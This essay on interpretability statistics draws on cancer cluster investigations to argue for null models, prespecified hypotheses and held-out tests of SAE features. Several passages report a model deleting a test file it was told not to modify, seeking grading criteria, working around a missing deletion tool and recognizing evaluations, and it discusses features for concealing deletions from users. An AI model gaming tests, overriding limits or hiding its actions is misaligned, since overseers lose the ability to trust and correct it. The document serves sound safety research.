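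Some researchers would do without the dictionary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the right units are the network's own neurons. Single neurons often seem to mix unrelated things, but Cammarata attributes much of this to flawed architectures and weak tools. In the early image model InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

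Cammarata preliminarily estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable.

If this is right, it's very good news, but the 90% depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself". These connections make sense once explained, but a person who already knows what a neuron responds to can connect almost anything. Cammarata's better evidence is that the offshoots appear one after another during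 training, which is harder to make up afterward.

Neurons have one advantage over SAE features, which is that their boundaries, like county lines, exist before anyone looks and don't depend on how someone trained a second network. But using neurons doesn't solve the counting problem. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its feed-forward layers, so a coincidence with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any given neuron would still occur in about 160 of them.

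### Dead salmon

The false patterns described so far came from searching too much. A method can also produce false patterns by itself, and counting the comparisons isn't enough to catch them. Researchers can check for this by running the method on something that can't contain what it is supposed to detect.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. Like many analyses at the time, it didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

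The AI version used BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so it had learned nothing about language. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect the correlations to survive such a correction.

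They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, and it predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. The probe had found a real signal rather than a fluke of many comparisons. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so the activations still carry traces of words like "awful", which the probe can learn to use. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network understands sentiment.

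The paper distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail, and each has a fairly close counterpart in cluster investigations:

| Failure | For a model | For a disease cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the data, settings or random seed, or nobody corrected for many tests | Four cases on two streets |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A single exposure proposed for nine unrelated cancers |
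| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two pollutants that reached the same houses |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read a concept, so the model is said to use it | More screening raises diagnoses, and people report more disease |

The random BERT results combine the first failure with the last. More data would help with estimation error, but it wouldn't fix a mismatch. For that, researchers need a null model, a version of the system without the mechanism they claim to have found. The paper suggests several:

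- Randomize all the weights, to see what the architecture and the input produce without any learning.
- Randomize only some blocks of the network, to see whether those blocks matter.
- Rotate the activations at random, which preserves the information in them but destroys any special role for particular units.
- Use an earlier checkpoint from training, to see whether the pattern was already there.
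- Shuffle the labels, to see how well the method does when there is nothing to find.

The calculation then matches the last step of Kulldorff's scan. Researchers apply the full method to B null models, count how many score at least as high as the real model, add 1, and divide by B + 1. Twenty null models are enough for a p-value of 0.048 if none of them scores as high as the real model, and the rotations and partial randomizations take very little compute even for a large model.

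The paper's tests each used 100 randomized networks. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from probes on the randomized networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the randomized networks only in the middle layers.

The third test used a small model called Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's initial word representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through randomized layers lowered this to 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. So the model learns some geography in its later layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

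The paper exempts exploratory work from these requirements, which seems right. An engineer should be free to browse features and form ideas about them. The null model becomes necessary when the engineer uses one of those ideas as evidence.

### Features from untrained networks

Researchers were already making comparisons with random networks in 2018, when they found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision, could still look sensible after the model's weights had been randomized. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), by Claudia Shi and colleagues, introduced formal tests for circuits, the small parts of a model that supposedly carry out a particular task. The researchers tested whether each of six circuits from earlier research preserved the model's behavior, whether the behavior was localized there, and whether the circuit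 contained unnecessary parts. Circuits that people had deliberately built into a model did well, while those that researchers had discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test for feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had another language model label each one, and measured how well the label predicted where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did noticeably worse only in the smaller models. When the researchers replaced each word's representation with fresh noise as a control, the scores fell nearly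 to chance.

One feature in a random network was active on "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The feature just responds to "Stark", but its label was "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", which would look very interesting in a safety report.

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* replied that features responding to just one word explain most of the result. These are the easiest features to label and score, and a random network has plenty of them. The commenters also pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023 and couldn't make sense of the features that responded to more than one word.

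Heap and colleagues largely agree. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained networks, the activity spread over more words in later layers, while in the random networks it stayed on one or a few. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many different words and still matched their labels well. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found something real, and explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing real.

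This is mildly encouraging for the "destroying evidence" feature. It was active on burned letters, shredded files and a wiped browser history, which don't share a word, so an untrained network probably wouldn't produce it. But comparison with an untrained network is a weak test. It would be more useful to know whether an arbitrary direction in a *trained* network could look just as convincing.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues come closer to testing that in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They kept the language model, mostly Google's Gemma-2-2B, unchanged and made the SAE partly random. In the main version, each feature's direction had to stay close to its random starting point throughout training.

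| Test | Normal SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from the label | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the label test, so 0.87 is very high. The labels weren't all trivial either. One was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

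The "partly random" SAEs could still learn quite a lot. Their directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, but a direction can do that and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a completely different, meaningful direction. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Learning the directions therefore helps, and the main, partly random version makes SAEs look worse than they are. Still, when they froze the part of the SAE that determines when each feature is active at random values, about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on the label test, so a researcher who looked only at the best features would find many that seemed convincing.

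They also ran SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost exclusively the most common ones. Features for deception or concealment are probably rare in ordinary text, so SAEs may be especially likely to miss them.

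Because of that gap, researchers can too easily discount an SAE result that fails to support an explanation. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to modify test files, and it deleted one that its changes had broken. Descriptions from an activation verbalizer mentioned grading on about 10% of the tokens. Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader, but was inclined to trust the verbalizer and attribute the missing feature to the limits of its SAEs. That may be right, but a matching feature would certainly have counted as support for the explanation, so its absence should count at least slightly against it. The task's instructions also mentioned a reward for passing tests, which alone might explain why the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned grading.

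### Choosing a comparison group

Researchers can compare a trained model with an untrained network, but if the claim is about when a pattern appears in the model's internal activity, it is often more useful to compare the same model in different situations. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it measured how often Mythos Preview seemed to recognize that it was being tested.

The tests were automated audits, in which another model plays out scenarios to look for bad behavior. Anthropic removed audits that openly mentioned an evaluation and applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies. It then checked both the verbalizer's descriptions and what the model wrote for signs that the model thought it was being tested. Of the audit turns, 83.0% showed no such awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed some, which the model mostly didn't express in writing.

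The 7.6% figure is hard to interpret alone because verbalizer output is sometimes fabricated. Anthropic therefore ran the same check on 465 transcripts of ordinary internal use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Of about 2,700 turns, seven showed unspoken awareness, or roughly 0.3%, and none showed spoken awareness. The CDC's formula gives a range of about 0.1 to 0.5%, but the real uncertainty is larger because turns from the same transcript aren't independent. The audit rate is nearly 30 times higher, which a general tendency of the verbalizer to mention tests can't explain.

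The rate also depends on the unit counted. In the audit data, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, about 29% of conversation branches showed the unspoken kind, and a majority of full transcripts contained some. Anthropic notes that a few audits ended with a debriefing that discussed the evaluation more openly, which may have raised the last figure. All three figures are valid, but comparing the audits' 29% of branches with Claude Code's 0.3% of turns would exaggerate the difference.

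Anthropic also built a separate probe for test awareness and found that it was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The system card presents four examples that both methods flagged, with the probe's reading in its top 5%. Even if the two methods were unrelated, both would flag about 1 turn in 260, so a large set of audits could supply four examples by chance.

The bigger problem is that the audits and the coding sessions differed in more than one way. The audits put the model in dramatic situations, such as an imminent shutdown or a request to buy enriched uranium, while the coding sessions were mostly routine work.

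| | Dramatic situation | Routine coding |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 7.6% of turns | ? |
| Real use | ? | 0.3% of turns |

The comparison is between diagonally opposite cells of this table, so it can't separate the effect of being in a test from the effect of being in a dramatic situation. Epidemiologists would recognize this as the mistake of comparing a retirement community's cancer rate with a college town's without adjusting for age. Anthropic acknowledges that the rate of spurious awareness could be higher than 0.3% in higher-stakes real deployments, which are the lower left cell.

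Filling in that cell would require real conversations that resemble the audits. In one audit, a credit union customer adds a beneficiary to an account and hints at suicidal thoughts, and the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety test. Real customers sometimes have such conversations too. If the verbalizer flagged 5% of turns in those, the subject matter would account for most of the 7.6%. If it flagged 0.3%, Anthropic would have good evidence that the model can distinguish audits from real conversations.

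## Stating the hypothesis before the test

Suppose the verbalizer flagged 2% of those real conversations. Someone who believes the model recognizes tests could point out that 2% is well below 7.6%, and a skeptic could reply that it is well above 0.3%. They could avoid the argument by agreeing on what each result would mean before anyone ran the check.

Prespecifying a hypothesis means writing down a claim and its test before examining the test data, wherever the idea came from. The record has to specify the data, the measurement, the comparison, and the results that would leave the claim unsupported.

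### What investigators fix in advance

The resident suspected the closed plant before any investigation began, but that was only a hunch. "The plant made people ill" could fit leukemia or asthma, on two streets or across the whole town, so almost any finding would seem to support it. A prespecified version might look like this:

| Choice | Hunch | Prespecified hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | Cancer | Acute myeloid leukemia, which some solvents can cause |
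| Population | People around here | Residents aged 20 and over |
| Area | Near the plant | Census blocks within a mile of the plant |
| Period | The last few years | Diagnoses from 2000 to 2019 |
| Reference group | It seems like a lot | The rest of the state, adjusted for age |
| Exposure | The smell | At least a year living in the area before the plant closed |
| Unsupported if | Hard to say | The interval for the SIR includes 1 |

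The CDC guidelines recommend most of this. Foster and colleagues tell investigators to write a formal case definition, covering the type of cancer, the population, the area and the period, before further analysis. The years of residence have to allow for the time a cancer takes to develop. The reference group should resemble the study population in age and income but not in the suspected exposure, because comparison with a town exposed to the same solvent would hide any effect. Goodman and colleagues want more specific wording, such as "glioblastoma multiforme" instead of "brain cancer", and measured concentrations of particular chemicals instead of "groundwater contamination".

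The guidelines also allow hypotheses to change during an investigation. If early work shows that a contaminant reached more people than expected, investigators should enlarge the study area to include them before starting the additional analyses. They can also update the hypothesis and then plan the tests around the new version. This seems right, but it means that whether a change is good practice depends on the reason for it. Investigators can move a boundary because a map of the pipes was wrong, but moving it because there are two more patients across the road is the Texas sharpshooter fallacy.

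A record of the original concern helps to tell these apart. Foster and colleagues recommend an intake form that records which cancers the caller reported, where and when they occurred, and what the caller suspects. Investigators need such a record to apply Goodman and colleagues' rule of judging a cluster by the concern people first raised.

### One period out of four at Woburn

The hypothesis in the Woburn investigation was fairly specific but still left much unspecified. Two city wells, G and H, supplied mostly the eastern part of Woburn from 1964 until 1979, when tests found trichloroethylene and other solvents in them. By 1986, doctors had diagnosed leukemia in 21 of the city's children, against 5.5 expected. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) examined whether the disease was associated with water from those wells. It compared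 19 of the children with 37 others of the same age, sex and race who didn't have leukemia.

The result of such a comparison is an odds ratio, the odds of exposure among the sick children divided by the odds among the healthy ones. A ratio of 1 means no association. The researchers calculated it for four periods, and also tested whether risk rose steadily from children with no exposure to those with the most:

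| Period of exposure | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Significant trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before conception until diagnosis | 2.39 | 0.54–10.59 | No |
| Two years before conception | 2.61 | 0.47–14.37 | No |
| Pregnancy | 8.33 | 0.73–94.67 | Yes |
| Birth until diagnosis | 1.18 | 0.28–5.05 | No |

The interval for pregnancy runs from a slightly lower risk to a risk almost a hundred times higher. The trend is better evidence, but it appeared in only one of four periods. Four independent tests at the 5% level have a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result when there is no real effect. These periods overlap, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The department reports that it ran the trend tests because the odds ratios were raised. It split pregnancy into trimesters for the same reason, but gave up because mothers' exposures in different trimesters were too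 similar to separate.

Other choices also changed the result. Nine of the 19 sick children and 12 of the 37 healthy ones had possible exposure before birth, which gives an odds ratio of 1.9 if we ignore the matching. The matched analysis, which is proper for this design, gives 5.70. Adjusting for the mother's age, smoking, drinking and social position raises it to 8.33. Restricting the study to acute lymphocytic leukemia, the type that most of the sick children had, lowers the matched figure to 2.86. None of these analyses is unreasonable, so it would help to know which one the researchers had chosen as the main test before they saw the results.

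The study also found that the children with leukemia were much more likely to have been breastfed, with an odds ratio of 10.17 and an interval of 1.22 to 84.58. The statistical evidence is stronger for breastfeeding than for the wells, because the interval for breastfeeding excludes 1. The department said the mechanism was unclear and drew no conclusion from the finding. The main reason to take the wells more seriously is that people suspected them before the study, which was done to test them.

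Its defenders have other arguments. *A case-control study of childhood leukemia in Woburn, Massachusetts* (Costas, Knorr and Condon, 2002) reports that the number of new cases has matched expectations since 1986, including eight consecutive years with none. A developing fetus could plausibly be more sensitive to solvents than a child. *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn* (Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen, 1986) had already found an association between leukemia and access to the water.

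These are decent arguments, but the return to normal is weaker evidence than it seems. Ordinary years would also follow a cluster that arose by chance. The earlier study isn't independent support either, since all 15 of its children with leukemia were among the state's 21. Costas, Knorr and Condon themselves urge caution about the size of the association.

Lagakos and colleagues had also studied illnesses other than leukemia. They reported associations with deaths around the time of birth, with kidney and lung disorders, and with a group of "environmental" birth defects that the department later called "arbitrarily constructed". The length of such a list partly reflects how many illnesses the study examined, though it can look like mounting evidence against the wells. In a 1986 *Comment* on the article, Brian MacMahon objected to treating it all as one "Woburn study". The leukemia study and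 the health survey were separate, with different strengths and weaknesses, and shared only an imprecise estimate of who drank the water.

### Girls at Toms River

In 1995, someone who worked at a children's hospital near Toms River noticed how many of its cancer patients came from the area. The state cancer registry confirmed an excess. For acute lymphocytic leukemia in girls under five, the SIR was 9.2, with an interval of 2.5 to 23. (An interval that wide corresponds to about four cases.)

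The New Jersey Department of Health and Senior Services' *Case-control Study of Childhood Cancers in Dover Township (Ocean County), New Jersey* (2003) calls itself exploratory, but it did name its primary hypotheses. Earlier environmental work had pointed to water from two public well fields, contaminated private wells, and air pollution from the Ciba-Geigy chemical plant. The study covered leukemia and cancers of the brain and nervous system, in two age groups, with exposure before birth, after birth or over both periods. It also examined boys and girls separately and together. Those choices alone leave room for 144 tests:

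4 exposures × 2 cancers × 2 age groups × 3 groupings by sex × 3 periods = 144

If none of the exposures had any effect, about seven of 144 tests would still be significant on average. The study also looked at many other factors. In the part based on birth certificates, children whose mothers had received inadequate prenatal care had significantly different odds of two cancers, with nearly four times the odds of leukemia and about one-eighth the odds of nervous system cancers. It's hard to think of a reason why poor prenatal care would cause one cancer and prevent another, but so many comparisons could easily produce both results by chance. The department acknowledged that some findings would probably be false positives, but didn't correct for this because statisticians disagree about whether such corrections are necessary.

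The study concluded that several of the suspected exposures before birth were associated with leukemia in girls but not in boys. Even that result differs between parts of the study. In one simplified analysis of the birth certificates, the odds ratio for girls' leukemia was 1.08 for water from the Parkway well field and 1.38 for the plant's air pollution.

The study still had strengths. The investigators chose their main suspects from contamination records, not from the patients' addresses. The staff who mapped the homes and those who calculated the exposures didn't know which children had cancer, so they couldn't tilt the estimates toward the expected answer. Defenders can also point out that the Woburn and Toms River investigations both implicated prenatal exposure to contaminated water, which is more agreement than two random searches would usually produce.

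Leukemia rates were raised in boys but not girls at Woburn, and in girls but not boys at Toms River. If someone had written down after Woburn that solvents in the water cause leukemia in boys, Toms River would have counted against the claim. A claim about both sexes would have had only partial support in either place. Since nobody had committed to either claim, people could read the second study as confirming the first. Both studies produced leads worth following up, but neither showed that the water caused the leukemia.

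### Causes that nobody predicted

Many important discoveries began without a hypothesis, which is an objection to requiring one before the test. Goodman and colleagues quote a complaint that cluster investigations go from "data toward a hypothesis", when science should work the other way around, but they also credit clusters with helping to reveal new infectious diseases, illnesses caused by poor nutrition, and several carcinogens. An investigator who had to name the cause first would have missed some of these discoveries.

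In 1971, three doctors in Boston compared eight young women who had a rare vaginal cancer with 32 healthy women, and asked about many aspects of their mothers' pregnancies. Seven of the patients' mothers had taken the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol while pregnant, and none of the healthy women's mothers had. If those seven mothers had been distributed at random among the 40, the chance that all seven would be patients' mothers would have been about 1 in 2.3 million. Even if the doctors had asked about 1,000 different exposures, the chance of a coincidence this strong would have been below 1 in 2,000. Doctors in New York soon found the same history in another group of patients.

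So a strong enough effect can be convincing even when it comes from an unplanned search. Most effects aren't that strong, and the search at Fallon, Nevada, is more typical. *Investigating Childhood Leukemia in Churchill County, Nevada* (Rubin, Holmes and colleagues, 2006) describes 16 children with leukemia in a county that would normally have had fewer than two. Investigators surveyed 205 people on more than 500 variables and tested samples from them for 139 chemicals. Testing so many possible causes was sensible, because the excess was large and there was no good suspect. But at the 5% level, about 25 of 500 survey answers would differ between sick and healthy families by chance, so a difference in any one of them could only suggest a cause. Goodman and colleagues recorded no link between the Nevada cluster and an exposure.

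The best reply to the objection is that finding a hypothesis and testing it are separate stages, and only testing requires prespecification and null models.

### Free choices in studying a feature

The psychologists' term for this kind of freedom is "researcher degrees of freedom". A researcher who studies a feature has at least six:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Layer | Early, middle, late, or several at once |
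| Dictionary | The SAE's size, training data and random seed |
| Prompts | Which tasks, how many, and how dramatic |
| Steering strength | How much to add or subtract, and at which tokens |
| Grader | A person or a model, and the instructions they follow |
| Label | "Destroying evidence", "guilt", "getting rid of things" |

Four layers, three dictionaries, five sets of prompts, four strengths, three graders and five labels make 3,600 possible analyses. Many would give nearly the same answer, so they amount to far fewer than 3,600 independent tests. But with only 14 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is above 50%.

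Some of these choices have no standard answer. Anthropic trained its SAE for Mythos Preview on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. It steered at every token, in some cases at several layers, and used directions from several different sources. These decisions are sensible, and Anthropic discloses them in the system card. But a reader can't tell from a list of settings whether the researchers would have kept trying others if the first had shown nothing.

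Because these tests are fast, an engineer can write the hypothesis first and then generate new transcripts to test it, while a health department often has to use registry data that the resident has already partly described over the phone. But the speed also lets the engineer run 14 versions of a test in a morning and remember only the one that worked.

### Turning an explanation into a claim

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability relies too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that could turn out to be wrong. They don't want researchers to give up intuition, which they consider essential for finding good questions. They illustrate the alternative by improving one weak hypothesis in steps. It concerns neurons that respond selectively to one thing, such as curves in an image, but the same steps work for the engineer's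 explanation:

| Strength | Leavitt and Morcos's example | "Destroying evidence" |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how a network works | Concealment is central to how the model handles deletions |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | If the model hides evidence, it should have a feature for that |
| Average | Removing selective neurons should make the network less accurate | Turning the feature down should change how the model reports deletions |
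| Strong | Removing curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing those should do more damage | Turning the feature down should make the model report deletions more often. If the feature only represents getting rid of things, it shouldn't |

The first version can't be wrong because "foundation" and "central" are too vague to rule anything out. The second is testable, but finding the neuron or the feature is weak evidence of what it does. The engineer's explanation was still at this second level, since the main evidence for it was that a suitable feature existed. The strong version specifies a rival explanation and a result that would distinguish the two.

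Even the strong version leaves most of the six choices open. A complete claim, written before the test, might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | During routine cleanup, the feature makes the model less likely to tell the user what it deleted |
| Rival explanation | The feature represents getting rid of anything, so turning it down won't make the model more open |
| Model and feature | The released model, and one numbered feature from the original layer and SAE |
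| Test cases | 400 new cleanup tasks, written by a colleague who hasn't seen the three transcripts |
| Steering | Subtract the feature's direction at every token, at a strength fixed after a pilot on 50 other tasks |
| Comparison | No steering, and 20 randomly chosen features that are about as active during cleanup, each subtracted at the same strength |
| Measurement | Whether the final message names everything the model deleted |
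| Grader | One model with a fixed prompt, which doesn't know which runs involved steering |
| Exclusions | Runs in which the model deletes nothing. If these exceed 10% in any condition, the test is void |
| Supported if | Full reports become more common, by a larger margin than with any of the 20 comparison features |
| Unsupported if | Any other valid result occurs |

Twenty comparison features, like twenty null models, keep the false positive rate just under 5%. The test needs 8,800 short runs.

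The 50 pilot tasks let the engineer find problems while the plan can still change. The steering might turn the text to nonsense, or the model might already report 98% of its deletions, which would leave little room for improvement. After the pilot, the plan should stay the same. If a problem appears later, such as a grader that misreads file names, the engineer can still fix it, but should disclose the change and report the original result too.

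Suppose the claim fails, but the engineer notices that the model became more open on the tasks that involved databases. That could be a real effect, but it's a new hypothesis and needs its own test. Even if the original claim succeeds, it covers only how the model reports deletions. The colleague's idea that penalties in training taught the model to hide its actions would need a separate claim, probably about the training data.

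### Scanning Mythos Preview's training

Anthropic's scan of Mythos Preview's training transcripts was partly planned in advance. Anthropic first chose a list of concepts, including reward hacking (getting credit for a task without really doing it), deception, unsafe behavior, distress and awareness of being tested. An automated process used pairs of contrasting examples to find SAE features for each concept. Anthropic then added notable features that researchers had come across while reading individual transcripts.

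The first part is good prespecification because the concept came before the feature, which came before the transcripts it flagged. The additions are useful for monitoring, but the transcripts that suggested them can't also be evidence that they work. Keeping the two lists separate in the results would take almost no effort.

The scan flags a transcript if any feature's peak activity exceeds that feature's 99th percentile, so the chance of flagging an ordinary transcript grows with the number of features. With 50 independent features, about 61% of ordinary transcripts (0.99⁵⁰) would stay below every threshold, and the scan would flag the other 39%. With ten features it would flag about 10%, and with 200 about 87%. Real features are often active together, which lowers these figures. Long transcripts could raise them if the thresholds were set on shorter ones, because the highest of 50,000 readings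 tends to be higher than the highest of 5,000.

Anthropic screened the flagged transcripts before treating any as findings. A Claude model sorted them into clusters, and the researchers removed the clusters in which the feature was active for an ordinary reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story with a deceitful character. They then filtered the rest for notable or concerning behavior and read the worst clusters themselves. In one resulting example, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria it would be graded on.

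This is a sensible way to find bad behavior, but the filtering makes it hard to say how much the features contributed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain something concerning, and the features are unrelated to it. The 50-feature scan would still flag about 39 of the 100 by chance. The filters would discard most of the harmless transcripts, leaving reviewers with about 39 cases of bad behavior. Each would have a highly active feature from a list of worrying concepts, and some of the feature labels would fit the behavior very well.

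Anthropic could test whether the features helped by putting an equal number of unflagged transcripts through the same filters and manual review. If those transcripts contained just as much bad behavior, the features added nothing to what the filters found on their own.

Another of Anthropic's examples would make a good prespecified test. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model considered this workaround. Anthropic worried that rewarding the workaround could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction. That concern depends partly on whether the feature was responding to the restriction. Researchers could write down beforehand that the feature should be more active when the model empties files because it has no deletion tool than when a user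 asks it to empty them. If the feature is equally active in both cases, the "guilt" label is probably wrong.

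## Testing on data that did not suggest the explanation

Testing an explanation requires held-out data, meaning data that played no part in suggesting or shaping it. If a researcher tested a precise hypothesis about the "guilt and shame" feature on the transcript that suggested it, the test would succeed because the feature was active there, and the researcher would learn nothing from the result.

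### Why the first cases can't count twice

In the state with 1,000 districts that each expect 2 cases in five years, a few districts will have 7 by chance. If one of them was just unlucky, it should have about 2 cases in the next five years. If a hazard has tripled its rate, it should have about 6. The chance of at least 5 new cases is 5% for the unlucky district and 71% for the hazardous one, so the number of new cases is good evidence about which explanation is right. The original 7 are much weaker evidence, because nobody would have looked at the district without them.

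Adding the old cases to the new ones spoils the test. If the next five years bring exactly the expected 2 cases, the ten-year total is 9 against 4 expected. The CDC interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases is then 1.02 to 3.96, so the district still has a "significant" excess after five ordinary years.

Investigators can look for new cases in later years, in other places with the same exposure, or among people not yet counted. Near the plant that coated metal parts, though, later years may be uninformative because the exposure has ended. Another town with a similar plant may have had less solvent in its air. Former residents who moved away before falling ill were exposed, but investigators have to find them.

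Investigators who leave out the four index patients must also leave their two streets and six years out of the expected count. Otherwise the expected count still includes the population those cases came from, which could hide a real excess.

### Fathers at Sellafield

Seascale is a village in north-west England, 3 km from the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant. In 1983, television journalists investigating cancer deaths near the plant found an unusual amount of childhood leukemia in the village. *The Seascale cluster* (Doll, 1999) reports five cases under the age of ten against 0.5 expected, an SIR of 10. The CDC's formula gives an interval of 3.2 to 20.7.

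Most people suspected radioactive waste. A government committee confirmed the excess within a year but found the doses far too low to explain it. A later estimate put them about 200 times too low. Some people replied that the waste might be much more dangerous than scientists thought. If so, childhood leukemia should also have risen after nuclear weapons tests spread very similar material around the world. *Childhood cancer research in Oxford III* (Kendall, Bithell and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of 11 cancer registries in nine countries that found no discernible rise.

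Martin Gardner, who had served on the government committee, then found a more promising explanation. *Results of case-control study of leukaemia and lymphoma among young people* (Gardner, Snee and colleagues, 1990) compared 97 patients born and diagnosed in West Cumbria with 1,001 other people from the same birth registers. Children were more likely to develop leukemia or non-Hodgkin's lymphoma if their fathers had received at least 100 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation at work before conceiving them (relative risk 6.42, interval 1.57 to 26.3). Damage passed on by the fathers would explain how the children could become ill despite their own low doses.

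That figure depends on four sick children and five healthy ones. The study also examined X-rays, infections, diet, play on the beach and several other factors. The relative risk for children of mothers aged 40 or over was 5.08, with a narrower interval of 1.66 to 15.53. More importantly, the patients included the Seascale children whose illnesses had prompted the study, so it couldn't independently test the explanation it suggested.

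Kinlen (1993) made this objection in *Can paternal preconceptional radiation account for the increase of leukaemia* and then looked at people whom Gardner's study had left out. Among young residents of Seascale who were born elsewhere, there were five cases of leukemia or lymphoma against 0.74 expected, and only one of the five patients had a father with a high dose. Among those born in the village, there were six cases against 0.38 expected, and five had fathers with doses of at least 90 mSv. Fathers' radiation exposure therefore couldn't explain the whole cluster.

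### Testing the idea elsewhere

Other researchers tested the hypothesis on new families. *Paternal Radiation Exposure and Leukemia in Offspring* (McLaughlin et al., 1993) studied children born near nuclear facilities in Ontario. *Cancer in the offspring of radiation workers* (Draper, Little et al., 1997) linked Britain's childhood cancer records to its national register of radiation workers and left out Gardner's cases.

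| Study | Children | Relative risk or odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | 66 with leukemia or non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, 404 controls | 6.42 (1.57–26.3) for fathers with at least 100 mSv |
| McLaughlin and colleagues | 112 with leukemia, 890 controls | 0.87 (0.32–2.34) for fathers with any recorded dose |
| Draper and colleagues | 35,949 with any cancer, plus matched controls | 1.77 (1.05–3.03) for leukemia or non-Hodgkin's lymphoma if the father was a radiation worker |

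The Ontario result is weaker evidence against Gardner than it looks. Only six fathers of sick children had any recorded dose, and the interval extends to 2.34. Gardner's figure for leukemia among children whose fathers had any dose record before conception was 1.71, which is well within that interval. A Scottish study had a similar problem, since only three fathers, all of them fathers of healthy children, had received 100 mSv or more.

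The British study is more damaging to the radiation explanation. It found a higher risk among radiation workers' children, but the risk did not rise with the father's dose, as it should have if radiation were the cause. The association was strongest for fathers whose doses were too low to detect, and there was no increase at 100 mSv or more. Sorahan, Haylock and colleagues (2003) reanalyzed essentially the same families and found the extra risk only where the father worked at a nuclear site around the time of conception. If radiation had permanently damaged the cells that produce sperm, children conceived after their fathers left should also have had a higher risk.

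*Leukaemia and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma in young persons resident in small areas* (Wakeford and Parker, 1996) examined another excess, 11 km from Seascale, and found it unrelated to fathers' recorded doses. Wakeford worked for the company that ran Sellafield, but the result agrees with those of the other studies. Kendall and colleagues report that researchers have largely abandoned Gardner's hypothesis.

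The antinuclear network WISE International reported that a later study by Dickinson and Parker found a dose-related risk among Sellafield workers' children. Those workers included the fathers in Gardner's study, so the later study partly re-examined the same families. A campaigner nevertheless welcomed it as a vindication of Gardner.

The British study also produced a surprising result. Mothers who had been radiation workers were five times as likely to have a child with cancer (confidence interval 1.42 to 26.94), based on 15 sick children and 3 healthy ones. This result was about as strong as Gardner's. The researchers marked it for further investigation, and a later team added 16,964 new patients and as many controls. The team found no significant increase in the new data.

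### The infection hypothesis

Kinlen had proposed a rival explanation in 1988, that childhood leukemia might be a rare response to a common infection, and that cases might rise when people from towns move into an isolated area where few residents have been exposed to it. Seascale was remote and had many professional families and traveling construction workers.

Kinlen could check the hypothesis in places with no nuclear plant. In the part of Scotland around the new town of Glenrothes, he found eight cases against 2.87 expected, an SIR of 2.8 with an interval of 1.2 to 5.1. He and his colleagues later found excesses in rural areas that had received wartime evacuees, soldiers, oil workers or construction crews.

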